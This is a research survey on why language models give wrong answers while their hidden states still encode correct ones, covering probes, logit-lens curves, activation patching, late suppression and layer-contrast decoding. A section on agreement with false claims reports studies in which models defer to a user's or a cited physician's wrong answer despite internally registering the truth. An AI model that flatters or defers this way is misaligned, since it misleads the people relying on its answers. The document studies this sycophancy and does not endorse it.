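### A wrong answer can leave the truth in the scores

A real readout has many more rows than the hidden state has dimensions (about 152,000 versus 4,096 in Qwen3-8B), so a direction that hardly affects the digits' scores will usually change the scores of other tokens. Even among the candidate answers, the correct one can be recoverable from the logits when a wrong one has the highest logit.

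Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give an example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Let the truth *Z* be 0 or 1, let the hidden state equal *Z*, and let the logits of the two answers be 0 and *Z* − 2. The second logit is either −2 or −1, so the model always picks the first answer and is wrong whenever *Z* is 1. But *Z* can still be recovered from the second logit, so the readout has lost no information, and a probe on either the hidden state or the logits would be right on every one of the model's errors.

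To show that the readout discards the correct answer, a study has to compare a probe on the last hidden state with a probe on the logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha made this comparison on Pythia-1.4B, using prompts that paired six names with six tasks and then asked which task went with one of the names. On the 193 prompts that the fully trained model got wrong, a probe on the hidden state was right 14.0% of the time and a probe on the candidates' logits was right 18.1% of the time. The difference between the two probes' average penalties was indistinguishable from zero.

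This result doesn't support the idea that the readout discards the answer, but it is only weak evidence against it. Picking one of the six tasks in the prompt at random would be right 16.7% of the time, and neither probe did much better than that, so the probes had found little information that the readout could discard. They were trained on only 20 examples per task and tested on prompts with unfamiliar wording.

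### Learning to read out

Training shapes the directions of both the hidden states and the readout, and the two can develop at different speeds. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked both across public snapshots of Pythia models. One of their tasks was to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". At each snapshot, they trained a probe on the last hidden state to tell whether the subject was singular or plural, and checked which verb the model's own readout scored higher.

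After 512 of 143,000 training steps, the probe was right 93% of the time in Pythia-6.9B, while the model's own readout was at chance (50%). Readouts from other intermediate snapshots, applied to the same hidden states, did no better than 49%. By step 2,000, both the probe and the model's own readout were right every time. According to He and colleagues, the hidden state at step 512 already separated singular from plural, but, as in the two-number example, along a direction that did not yet affect the difference between the model's scores for "are" and "is".

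Some gaps remained at the end of training:

| Task | Model | Probe before training | Probe at the end | Readout at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet" (are/is) | Pythia-6.9B | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| "The author that admires the senators" (likes/like) | Pythia-1B | 56% | 100% | 79% |
| "Which is greater, 64 or 84?" | Pythia-6.9B | 86% | 100% | 63% |
| The same question with "smaller" | Pythia-6.9B | 86% | 100% | 45% |

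The two number tasks have the largest gaps but are the least informative. A probe was already right 86% of the time on a model with random weights, probably because it could learn a value for each number from the number's token. He and colleagues point out that these results don't show that the model encodes the comparison. The sentence about the author is better evidence, because its probe started near chance.

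They also tested whether the readout's speed of learning affects the gap between a probe and the readout. They trained three models with 31 million parameters from the same starting weights, changing only how fast the readout learned. The gap closed by step 2,048 in the run with the slowest readout and by step 1,024 in the other two. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats, so the slow readout had mostly caught up. The experiment shows that the readout's learning rate can affect how early in training information reaches the output, at least in one small model with one run per setting.

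Swapping readouts gave less consistent results. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, applying the readout from training step 1,000 to Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256 lowered the next-token loss by 1.50 nats. But the same swap raised the loss by 0.73 nats on English, which made up only 2.3% of the tokens. A later readout therefore doesn't always work better for earlier states.

All these measurements are of the last layer at different stages of training. They show that a probe and the readout can give different answers from the same hidden state, which is the mechanism in the two-number example, but they don't show whether the correct answer is most readable in a layer before the last.

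Even after training, a model can fail to output a correct answer that is readable in one of its layers. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested a probe at a selected layer on Pythia-1.4B's errors on the name-and-task prompts. The probe identified the right task in 75 of 330 errors (23%) at step 1,000 and in 225 of 272 (83%) at the end of training. Some of the increase may come from the choice of layer, which could differ between the two snapshots.

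Garcia suggests that a mismatch might persist because training pulls the row for "3" towards the average hidden state at positions where "3" comes next. Most of these states come from dates, lists and other text that involves no counting, so training does little to align the row with a count. Training the digit rows on counting raised their average cosine with the count direction from 0.007 to 0.028, while training them on arithmetic hardly changed it. These results support the explanation for counting, but they don't show that other errors have the same cause.

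### Working out an answer before choosing its word

The layers after the peak may also be needed to map the answer to the word that the prompt requires. In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024), Tao, Chen and Liu tested the hypothesis that a model first infers an answer and then does this mapping. They gave models examples of sentence pairs, with labels showing whether the second sentence followed from the first. Some prompts used the labels "true" and "false", and others used "cat" for true and "dog" for false.

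The test used activation patching. Suppose the model answers "true" to one pair of sentences, and "dog" to another pair in a prompt with the cat-and-dog labels. Tao and colleagues copied the last position's hidden state from the first run into the second, at the same layer. If that state contained an answer the model had not yet tied to a word, the second run's answer should change from "dog" to "cat", a word neither run had produced.

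In Gemma-7B, which has 28 layers, the outcome depended on where they made the copy:

| Layer of the copy | Usual result |
|---|---|
| 1–17 | "dog", the second run's original answer |
| 18–20 | "cat", in at least 70% of cases for nearly all sets of labels |
| 21–27 | increasingly "true", the first run's word |

The copied state might have carried the first pair of sentences rather than an answer, leaving the second run to work out the relation between them. To test this, Tao and colleagues used "true" and "false" in both runs but gave the first run a different task, such as detecting whether a sentence contained a negation. Copying the first run's state could change the second run's answer to match the first run's task, and the effect appeared at about the same layers. The success rates were less consistent than in the main experiment, but the results make it unlikely that the state carried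 only the sentences.

The patching shows that, around layers 18 to 20, the state at the last position can transfer an answer between sets of labels. The idea that the model has two separate functions is an interpretation of this result, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say what the first function computes. They found similar patterns in three other models, with up to 70 billion parameters, but only for classification tasks. They mostly limited the analysis to settings where the model was right more than 70% of the time.

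Gupta and colleagues describe a different order in Pythia-6.9B. With the tuned lens, the permitted labels reached the top of the ranking within the first half of the layers, and the choice between them came later. Both accounts could be true of one model, because a lens that reads vocabulary scores can show the labels rising while the answer is still developing along a direction those scores don't reflect.

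Even a clean division into two steps wouldn't by itself make the correct answer peak first. If "cat" always means true, a probe that can decode "true" at layer 18 can also predict "cat" there, because the two targets differ only in name. If the first step infers the wrong answer, a probe for the output could succeed at that layer too. The correct answer would peak earlier only if the first step got it right and the second changed it, and Tao and colleagues didn't study errors of this kind.

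### Why middle layers often suit probes

Middle layers also do well on tasks unrelated to wrong answers. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested hidden states on 32 tasks that use a vector to represent a text. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. Picking the best of many layers explains part of this advantage, but probably not the larger gains.

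The reason for this is less certain. Skean and colleagues suggest that middle layers balance keeping information against discarding irrelevant detail. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, estimated the number of independent dimensions along which hidden states vary at each layer. In most of their five models, this number peaked between layers 6 and 20 of 32, and probes for grammar and meaning began to work fairly well around the peak. The peak was much lower for shuffled text and absent in untrained models, so it reflects something the models learned about language.

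*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that middle layers compress the hidden states into very few directions. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result, although it seems to be the opposite, because Cheng and colleagues compared the last position across thousands of texts, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the positions within each text. In the middle layers, the first token's vector can become a thousand times larger than the others and dominate the comparison within a text. The states at the last position can still vary in many ways from one text to another.

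Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed that these huge vectors cause the compression. When they removed the first layer's MLP output at the first token in Llama 3 8B, the compression disappeared. They also propose that early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it, and roughly the last 15% of layers refine it for predicting the next token. This fits their finding that tasks that represent a text as a vector work best at middle layers, while generating text benefits from the full depth. The removal experiment doesn't show that compression makes middle layers easier to probe.

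Research on other kinds of models gives some support to the idea that last layers specialise in the training task. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) cites work on networks trained to colour black-and-white pictures, where the networks' middle layers were the most useful for classifying images. A language model's task is to predict one token, so other information, such as the exact count in Venkatesh's apple lists, can be less useful in its last layers.

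Ravulapalli and Chadha found that the gap in probe accuracy between layers of Pythia-1.4B grew during training. By the end, a probe at the best layer was 32 percentage points more accurate than one at the last layer. This is what we would expect from specialisation, but they caution that it doesn't show that information disappears at the last layer or explain the model's errors.

Some information is easier to decode from later layers than from middle ones. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found a low point between 40% and 60% of the way through the layers, and hidden states cleanly separated texts by meaning only after that. In Karim and colleagues' recall task, the correct word was easiest to decode at the last of the three points they tested.

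Probe accuracy for the correct answer could therefore peak early partly because probes tend to work well on middle layers in general. Experiments on counting could check this by also probing for something irrelevant to the answer, such as the colour of the largest shape. If that probe peaked at the same layer as the one for the correct count, the peak would be weak evidence of how the model answers the question.

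## How a different answer wins in the last layers

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. A probe recovers "Canberra" from the middle layers, but the model answers "Sydney". The later layers could produce this error in at least three ways. They may add too little to the score of "Canberra" for it to overtake "Sydney" (weak support). A few components near the end may lower the score of "Canberra", or raise the score of "Sydney" above it, when "Canberra" would otherwise have won (late suppression). Or the later layers may overwrite the information, so that a probe can no longer recover "Canberra" from their hidden states (erasure).

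After weak support or late suppression, the last hidden state may still encode "Canberra", but after erasure, any attempt to correct the answer would have to draw on an earlier layer or another position in the text.

### The selection margin

Ruscio and Thompson analyse errors like this one through the selection margin,

*M* = *z*₁ − *z*₂

where *z*₁ is the logit of the correct token and *z*₂ that of its strongest competitor. The correct token wins if *M* is positive. Its logit is the product of two numbers:

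*z*₁ = *s* · |*w*₁|

The vector *w*₁ is the correct token's row in the unembedding matrix, and its length (norm), |*w*₁|, is the same for every prompt. The support *s* measures how far the normalised final hidden state extends in the direction of *w*₁. If the support is 10 and the norm is 1.2, the correct token's logit is 10 × 1.2 = 12. If a competing token has a logit of 14, the margin is −2 and the model gives the wrong answer.

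A researcher can raise the support by adding a vector to the hidden state in the direction of *w*₁. Raising it from 10 to 12 gives the correct token a logit of 14.4, which would beat 14. But the rows of two similar tokens, such as two city names, often point in partly the same direction, so the edit lifts the competitor too. If the competitor gains 0.3 logits for every unit of added support, it rises to 14.6 and still wins. With a support of 13, the correct token reaches 15.6 and the competitor only 14.9. In general, after an edit that sets the support to *T*, the competitor stays ahead if

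*z*₂ + (*T* − *s*) · *c* > *T* · |*w*₁|

where *c* is the overlap, 0.3 in the example.

The margin also splits into a part that reflects the model's general preference and a part that depends on the question. Let *h* be the final hidden state for one question and *h̄* the average over all the questions in the test. Then

*M* = *h̄* · (*w*₁ − *w*₂) + (*h* − *h̄*) · (*w*₁ − *w*₂)

The first term is the baseline margin, and the second is the contextual margin. For example, if a margin of −2 consists of a baseline margin of −1.5 and a contextual margin of −0.5, most of the wrong token's lead comes from a preference the model has on average across the questions.

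In the eight models that Ruscio and Thompson tested first, the wrong token had a higher baseline logit than the correct one in 67% to 82% of failures. This is partly because they chose the highest-scoring wrong token in the whole vocabulary as the competitor, and that token will tend to score well on most questions. Common words had higher baseline logits, with correlations of about 0.50 to 0.57. But when Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction associated with word frequency from the final hidden state, the correct token won in only 2% to 5% of failures. A bias towards common words therefore contributes to these errors but doesn't explain most of them.

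### Why a falling logit-lens curve fits all three mechanisms

Researchers often infer suppression or erasure from a logit-lens curve in which the correct answer rises and then falls. Suppose that at layer 24 the lens gives the correct token a logit of 8 and its competitor a logit of 6. If these were the only two candidates, the correct token would have a probability of 88%. At the last layer, its logit is 2 below its competitor's, and its probability is 12%.

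The competitor could have risen to 10 while the correct token stayed at 8, or the correct token could have dropped to 4 while the competitor stayed at 6. Both cases produce the same probabilities. Plotting the logits separately would distinguish them, but it wouldn't show why the correct token's logit dropped. The readout rescales every hidden state to a standard size before it computes the logits. If later layers add a large vector in an unrelated direction, the rescaling shrinks everything already in the stream in proportion. The correct token's logit could therefore fall from 8 to 4 without any component subtracting from that token's direction.

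A fall in the curve doesn't prove that the model erased the correct answer either, because the answer could have moved to directions that the readout doesn't use, where a probe could still find it easily. So all three mechanisms can produce the same curve, and only other experiments can distinguish them.

### Weak support in factual questions

Ruscio and Thompson asked each of these eight models, which have 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 factual questions. Each model ranked another token above the correct first token in 358 to 426 cases. In a substantial minority of these failures, a trained probe could read the correct token from the middle layers. But a control probe, trained with randomly chosen answers marked as correct, found it in 10% to 15% of them, so chance could account for a third to a half of the first probe's successes.

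They then raised the correct token's support in each failure to its median level in the same model's successful cases. The correct token then ranked first in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with less than 1% after a random change of the same size. Setting the competitor's support to its usual level in successful cases corrected only 3% to 8% of failures, although this edit could also raise the competitor's support if it was already low.

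The high recovery rate isn't evidence that the models had the correct answers. The researcher has to know the right token to make the edit, and giving the same support to a wrong author would probably make the model name that author. The edit also worked at least as well on answers that weren't readable with the logit lens. When Ruscio and Thompson paired readable and unreadable failures with similar margins, the readable ones recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points, though the difference was clearly larger than chance in only five. So an answer that is readable in the middle layers isn't necessarily close to winning in the last layers.

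In most of the remaining failures, the original competitor stayed ahead, as the formula above predicts from the unedited state. These cases made up 7% to 16% of all failures in the first eight models. In five newer Qwen3 models, they were more common at small sizes. The edit corrected 47% of failures in the smallest of these five (0.6 billion parameters) and 85% in the largest (14 billion).

Getting the first token right usually wasn't enough, and the models went on to write a fully correct answer in only 31% to 38% of the original failures. If the answer is "San Diego", a model pushed into starting with "San" may still continue with "Francisco".

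Better evidence for weak support comes from questions that a model answers correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another, for example with "Q:" and "A:" instead of "Question:" and "Answer:". Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 such pairs of prompts per model. They took the last position's hidden state three quarters of the way through the layers of the successful run and copied it into the failing run. The remaining layers then ranked the correct token first in 56% to 89% of cases, but in at most 12% when the copied state came from a different question. In these pairs, most of the difference between success and failure already existed before the last quarter of the model, and the last layers didn't block a correct answer that had enough support.

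Late layers can also add support for the correct answer. When Ruscio and Thompson copied only the outputs of the late MLP blocks from the successful run, the correct token won in 50% to 90% of pairs. The signal that the logit lens detects in the middle layers also seems to matter. Removing the correct token's direction where the lens detected it best lowered the final margin by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. Ruscio and Thompson warn that some of the layer assignments behind this result still need checking, but results were similar in the Qwen3 models.

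The pairs are a favourable sample, because the model can already produce the answer in another format. For many of the other failures, the model may never have learned the answer.

### Late suppression in letter counting

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that a few late components suppress the correct answer when models count letters. A typical prompt is "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the correct answer is 3. The correct answers to their 10,000 test prompts were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3. Small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models were right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers.

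Linear probes did much better on words they hadn't seen in training. In Qwen2.5-3B, they were over 90% accurate in the early layers when predicting a letter's count within a single token, and over 80% accurate for the whole word at the word's last token. At the end of the prompt, where the model computes its answer, accuracy stayed below 80%. The count is therefore harder to decode there, and this alone could leave it with weak support.

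The evidence for suppression comes mainly from the logit lens. In about 100 errors per model, Datta and colleagues measured the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the correct count, before and after each block. The last few blocks widened it most:

| Block | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | 4 points | Negligible |
| Attention in the last layer | 9 points | 0.2 points |
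| MLP in the last layer | 8 points | 7.5 points |

The gap can widen even when the correct count becomes more likely. If a block raises the wrong answer from 10% to 50% and the correct one from 5% to 25%, the gap grows from 5 to 25 points. Because the sample includes only errors, the gap has to open at some layer. In models where the lens shows numbers only near the end, it will open there whatever the cause.

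Qwen often answers "1", so a simpler explanation is that its last blocks may raise the score of "1" for every word, including words in which the letter occurs once. "1" would then be a default answer, and Qwen might not give the correct count even if these blocks stopped raising "1". This explanation is compatible with Datta and colleagues' description of the late blocks as amplifying default strategies. They could test it by measuring what the same blocks do when "1" is correct.

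Activation patching by Datta and colleagues gives some further support for suppression. They changed the word or the letter in a prompt, then copied the outputs of individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) from the original run into the altered one. If a head helps the model count, this should move the answer towards the original count. One head in Qwen2.5-3B moved it the other way, by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two runs. They place this head in the final layer, but its label, L32, puts it a few layers before the end of a 36-layer model, so it may not be in any of the blocks in the table. No single head had a strong, consistent role in carrying the count to the last position.

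Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern, as did versions trained to follow instructions. Removing the suspected blocks to see whether the correct counts return would be a more direct test. Venkatesh's experiment on lists of apples came closer to this. Replacing the output of one late MLP block moved some of Llama-3.2-3B's wrong answers to or near the correct count.

### False examples in the prompt

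The idea that late layers override a correct answer goes back to 2023 experiments by Halawi and colleagues, who gave models prompts full of mislabelled examples. At every layer, they compared the models' accuracy on these prompts with their accuracy on correctly labelled ones. Accuracy was similar in the early layers, then diverged sharply at what they call the critical layer, where the gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the gap reached this point between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

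To find out which late components were responsible, they set the outputs of late attention blocks, late MLP blocks or both to zero. Average accuracy with mislabelled examples changed as follows, with standard errors of about 1.5 points:

| Model | Full model | Without late attention | Without late MLPs | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
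| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

In GPT-J, removing late attention raised accuracy by ten points on these prompts and lowered it by only one on correctly labelled prompts. The effect was smaller in GPT-2 XL, and there was no clear effect in GPT-NeoX.

Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual heads that copy false labels. In a toy task, the examples might label several vegetables as "sport" before the model has to classify "beet". Some late heads attended to the word "sport" after the earlier vegetables and raised its logit. The paper calls them false induction heads, after induction heads, which continue a pattern by copying what followed a similar item earlier in the text. The top five in GPT-J raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of five heads, the average was close to zero.

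Removing these five heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false examples by an average of 38.9% across 14 datasets. This is good evidence of late suppression, because the researchers chose the heads using the toy task and the benefit carried over to other tasks. The benefit was less consistent when only half of the examples had false labels, with an average reduction of about 15% and a larger gap on some datasets.

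These heads raise the wrong answer, so the correct label can lose without any component lowering it. The setting is also unusual because the prompt consistently calls vegetables "sport", which gives the model a pattern to continue. When a model miscounts apples, the prompt contains no such pattern.

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, used only one false example among as many as eight. They chose tasks that the models couldn't do without examples, such as working out which arithmetic operation an unknown symbol stands for. The false example lowered the accuracy of four Qwen3 and Llama models by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the false example's rule 81% of the time.

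Probes could detect both rules in the early and middle layers. The logit lens showed almost no preference for either rule until the late layers, where both became more likely together. At the last layer, the correct rule had an average probability of 39% and the false rule 22%, compared with 53% and 0% without the false example. The averages show no sign that the correct rule took an early lead and then lost it, but they include trials that the model got right and might hide a reversal in the trials it got wrong.

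Jiao and colleagues identified two groups of heads. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in the early and middle layers, attend heavily to particular positions among the examples and change their output sharply when the example there is false. "Susceptible heads", mostly in the late layers, are those whose preference for the correct rule drops most. Removing eight vulnerability heads from Llama-3.2-3B improved accuracy by 11.1%, and removing five susceptible heads from Qwen3-0.6B improved it by 10.3%. These are relative gains, so an accuracy of 50% would rise to about 55%. In Qwen3-4B, removing heads improved accuracy by no more than 2%, whichever set was removed.

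Removing random heads usually made accuracy worse, so the chosen heads seem to matter. But some of the damage starts before the late layers, when the false example enters the computation.

### Agreement with a false claim

A false statement from a user or an expert can also make a model abandon a correct answer. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used trivia questions in which the user proposes a wrong answer and asks whether it is correct. At each layer, Pandey used the logit lens to compare trials in which the model went on to disagree with trials in which it agreed. The gap between the two groups peaked before the end in two smaller models, but not in Llama-3.1-70B:

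| Model | Layer of the largest gap | Largest gap | Gap at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 19 of 26 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 30 of 32 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 of 80 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Pandey reads the fading peaks as a sign that the smaller models reach the correct answer and then override it. The measure can't show this because it is a difference between two groups of trials. At Gemma's peak, the disagreeing trials might be at +10 and the agreeing trials at −10. The agreeing trials would then lean most strongly towards agreement at the layer where the model supposedly has the correct answer. A separate curve for the agreeing trials would show whether they ever favoured disagreement.

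Other experiments in the same study give better evidence that the models register the error. Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their output changes when a user's claim is false, and again by how much it changes for a false statement on its own. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same in both rankings. Setting those 13 to zero raised the model's agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging separate statements barely changed (from 69% to 70%). The heads evidently contribute much of the model's tendency to disagree. In Qwen3-8B, however, silencing the corresponding heads reduced agreement by 61 percentage points, so they don't have the same role in every model.

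Qwen3-8B also provides evidence against erasure. It agreed with every false claim in one set of tests. Yet a probe trained at layer 30 of 36 to tell users' false claims from true ones could also separate false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85, so something related to truth was still decodable late in the model. In Mistral-7B, extra training reduced agreement from 28% to 2% but barely changed the equivalent probe's score, which went from 0.844 to 0.836.

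In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about multiple-choice medical questions. After the answer options, they added a hint that someone "thinks the answer is B", where B was wrong. They attributed the hint to people ranging from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician. The physician's hint lowered accuracy from roughly 60% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The student's hint had a much smaller effect.

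In the logit lens, the hinted letter overtook the correct one for good at layer 17 of 32 in Llama, layer 28 of 42 in Gemma and layer 29 of 36 in Qwen. Joswin and colleagues then trained linear and MLP probes to predict the correct letter from hidden states on prompts without a hint, and tested them on prompts with one. On questions where the hint had changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after the crossover. Where the hint had not changed its answer, they remained almost perfectly accurate. Joswin and colleagues conclude that the hint erases the correct answer.

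An accuracy of 5% is too low to be explained by erasure alone. If the states held no information about the answer, a probe choosing among four letters would be right about 25% of the time, so a probe that scores 5% must be systematically picking a wrong letter. Joswin and colleagues attribute this to the hinted letter now occupying the directions where the probe had learned to find the correct one.

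The probes may have learned to detect the letter the model is about to give. The model had answered every question in this test correctly without a hint, so its own answer was also the correct letter. A probe for the model's own answer would score above 90% without the hint and close to zero once the answer changed, even if the correct letter were still encoded along other directions. Joswin and colleagues argue that the failure of both kinds of probe rules out the correct letter having moved to other directions, but neither kind was trained on states with a hint.

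A hint that follows the question and answer options also cannot change their hidden states, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Anything those states encode about the correct answer therefore remains available to later layers. The probes covered only the last position of the prompt, so they did not test those states.

Joswin and colleagues also subtracted the last position's state without the physician's hint from its state with the hint. Adding this difference to the state without the hint, at the crossover layer, produced the hinted answer in 63% to 82% of the questions where the hint had changed the answer. This is equivalent to activation patching, because adding the difference turns one state into the other. The result shows that the last position carries most of the hint's effect by that layer. Adding the average difference across questions had almost no effect,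 which suggests that there is no general "trust the physician" direction to subtract.

When the models wrote out their reasoning, it sometimes included the correct content despite the hint. For a diabetic patient who had gone without insulin, Gemma correctly worked out that the urine should contain little bicarbonate, but then chose the hinted option, which listed bicarbonate as raised.

### Tests that separate the mechanisms

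Two experiments on the same set of errors would distinguish the mechanisms. The first is to train a new probe at each layer to predict the correct answer on trials the model gets wrong, then test it on other errors. The second is to remove suspected late components and see whether the correct answer returns.

| Mechanism | New probe on errors, at the last layers | Removing the suspected late components |
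|---|---|---|
| Weak support | Can still find the correct answer | Does not bring it back |
| Late suppression | Can still find the correct answer | Brings it back |
| Erasure | Fails, though it succeeds at earlier layers | May bring it back, if they did the overwriting |

For the medical questions, training the probe on errors would mean using hidden states from prompts with a hint and labeling them with the correct letter. In Karim and colleagues' word-recall task, a probe could often recover the correct word from the last hidden state on error trials, so erasure can't explain the errors where it did. If a probe fails, the researchers should also try other positions and a nonlinear probe. Even if those fail too, the original prompt can in principle be recovered from the last hidden state, so "erased" can only mean that a specific method no longer finds the answer.

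Experiments that remove components also need controls. Researchers should choose the components on one set of questions and test them on another, as Halawi and colleagues did, and compare the effect with that of removing random components. They should also check that the model gives the correct answer across many different questions, because removing a default of "1" might only replace it with a default of "2". If removing components has no effect, that is weaker evidence against their role in a large model, where other components can compensate. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of 57 heads with their averages changed agreement with false claims no more than doing the same to random heads, but removing a single direction from the residual stream raised agreement by 10.5 points.

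## Whether the earlier answer can be recovered

If a model's hidden states contain usable evidence for the correct answer, a program should be able to use it to improve the model's answers without being given the correct ones. Ruscio and Thompson's edits to the correct token's support don't meet this standard, because the researchers had to know the correct token before making them.

Recovering the correct answer is stronger evidence that the model had already encoded it when the recovery method adds little information of its own. Suppose raising the threshold for "yes" by the same amount on every question corrects hundreds of wrong answers. One number can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the model's own scores must already have separated most valid cases from invalid ones. If only a trained probe recovers the answers, the probe may have learned to do part of the computation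 itself.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) use this difference to sort failures on yes-or-no questions. When a model's replies are no better than chance, they check whether a linear probe and the model's margin (the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no") still distinguish the two kinds of question.

| Model's own margin | Linear probe | What could restore the answers |
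|---|---|---|
| Separates them | Separates them | A different threshold |
| Near chance | Separates them | A method with access to the hidden states |
| Near chance | Near chance | Neither of these |

### Stopping before the last layers

Early exit uses a logit-lens reading from an intermediate layer as the model's answer. By stopping GPT-J at layer 16, Halawi and colleagues recovered ten of the 28 points of accuracy that the model had lost when given false examples. With correct examples, stopping there lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 64.0%. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-NeoX, early exit improved accuracy only a little with false examples and barely reduced it with correct ones.

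A fixed exit layer treats every prompt alike. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, let the exit depend on the question. For classification tasks, their program works as follows:

1. After each layer in the second half of the model, it applies the readout and finds the most probable of the permitted labels.
2. If that label's probability reaches a threshold λ, the program gives it as the answer and stops.
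3. If no layer reaches the threshold, the program discards the examples and has the model answer the question without them.

To choose λ, they take questions with known answers and compare the program's errors with those the model makes without examples. A question scores +1 if only the program gets it wrong, −1 if only the model without examples does, and 0 otherwise. They then look for a λ that keeps the average score below a chosen limit, with a statistical guarantee for new questions of the same mix. A limit of 0.05 allows up to five more errors per 100 questions than the model would make without examples.

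The average stayed within the limit across nine tasks and five models. This shows that the program limits harm, but not that it recovers answers from earlier layers. A threshold λ too high for any layer to reach would also meet the limit, because the program would always ignore the examples and the average would be exactly zero. The comparison with the full model is more relevant to recovery. On most datasets, a broad range of thresholds gave better accuracy with false examples than running all the layers.

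The loss of accuracy on prompts with helpful examples varied by task. On some tasks, Wynn and colleagues found thresholds that kept at least 95% of the accuracy gained from correct examples and still beat the full model on false ones. On others, they had to give up more of one benefit to get the other. The guarantee also covers only the average over the mix of prompts. If correct examples lower the error rate by 20 points on half the questions and false ones raise it by 20 points on the other half, the average change is zero, even though the false examples are as harmful as before.

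### Subtracting an earlier layer

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", is an older method that also reads intermediate layers, but it assumes that they are less accurate than the last one. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the capital of Washington State. The probability of "Seattle" is similar at every layer, while the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises in the later layers. DoLa favours the token whose probability has risen most.

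At each token, the program applies the readout to a set of earlier layers and picks the layer *M* whose probabilities differ most from those of the last layer, *N*. It then scores each candidate token *x* by

score(*x*) = log *q*_N(*x*) − log *q*_M(*x*)

where *q* is the probability at the given layer. Only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability are eligible. Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.5 at both layers, and "Olympia" rises from 0.05 to 0.3. Their scores are 0 and log 6, so DoLa makes "Olympia" six times as likely as "Seattle", although the model itself preferred "Seattle".

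DoLa would make the correct answer even less likely if that answer lost probability in later layers. If "Canberra" falls from 0.6 in an earlier layer to 0.3 in the final one while "Sydney" rises from 0.2 to 0.6, DoLa strengthens "Sydney" because its probability rose. DoLa's successes are therefore not evidence that models override an earlier correct answer.

The original gains came from Meta's first LLaMA models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With DoLa, the 7-billion-parameter model gave its highest score to the right option 32.2% of the time, up from 25.6%. The three larger models changed by about a point or less on this measure, but all four models improved by 13 to 23 points on a second measure, which averages over all the true and false options. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar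 gain for the 7B model (from 25.3% to 34.6%), but finds that contrasting layers made Gemma-2-2B less accurate on another factual test, FACTOR.

The gains may not carry over to models trained to follow instructions. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Ao Sun (2026) tried seven versions of DoLa on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They scored 58% to 60% on TruthfulQA, compared with about 61% for greedy decoding. The differences are too small to show that DoLa lowered the score, and Sun had to rewrite the method for this model, but a gain as large as the original one would probably have been visible. Asking the same model to reason first raised its score to 73%, although that prompt did not help Qwen2.5-7B on the same test.

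The earlier layers may sometimes contain little to recover. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied wrong answers to factual questions that models gave with an average token probability of at least 95%. DoLa reduced these errors in Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 324 to 297 while keeping 97.1% of the correct answers. In Mistral-7B, the correct token ranked first in only about 4% of such errors. This is partly because they selected errors where the wrong answer had most of the probability, which left little for the right one. The stronger evidence is that linear probes on the intermediate layers did not find the correct token either.

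### Moving the threshold for "yes"

Villuri and colleagues give the clearest case of a correct answer that is still present at the output. They showed models a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added "not". Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200, so its accuracy was 50%.

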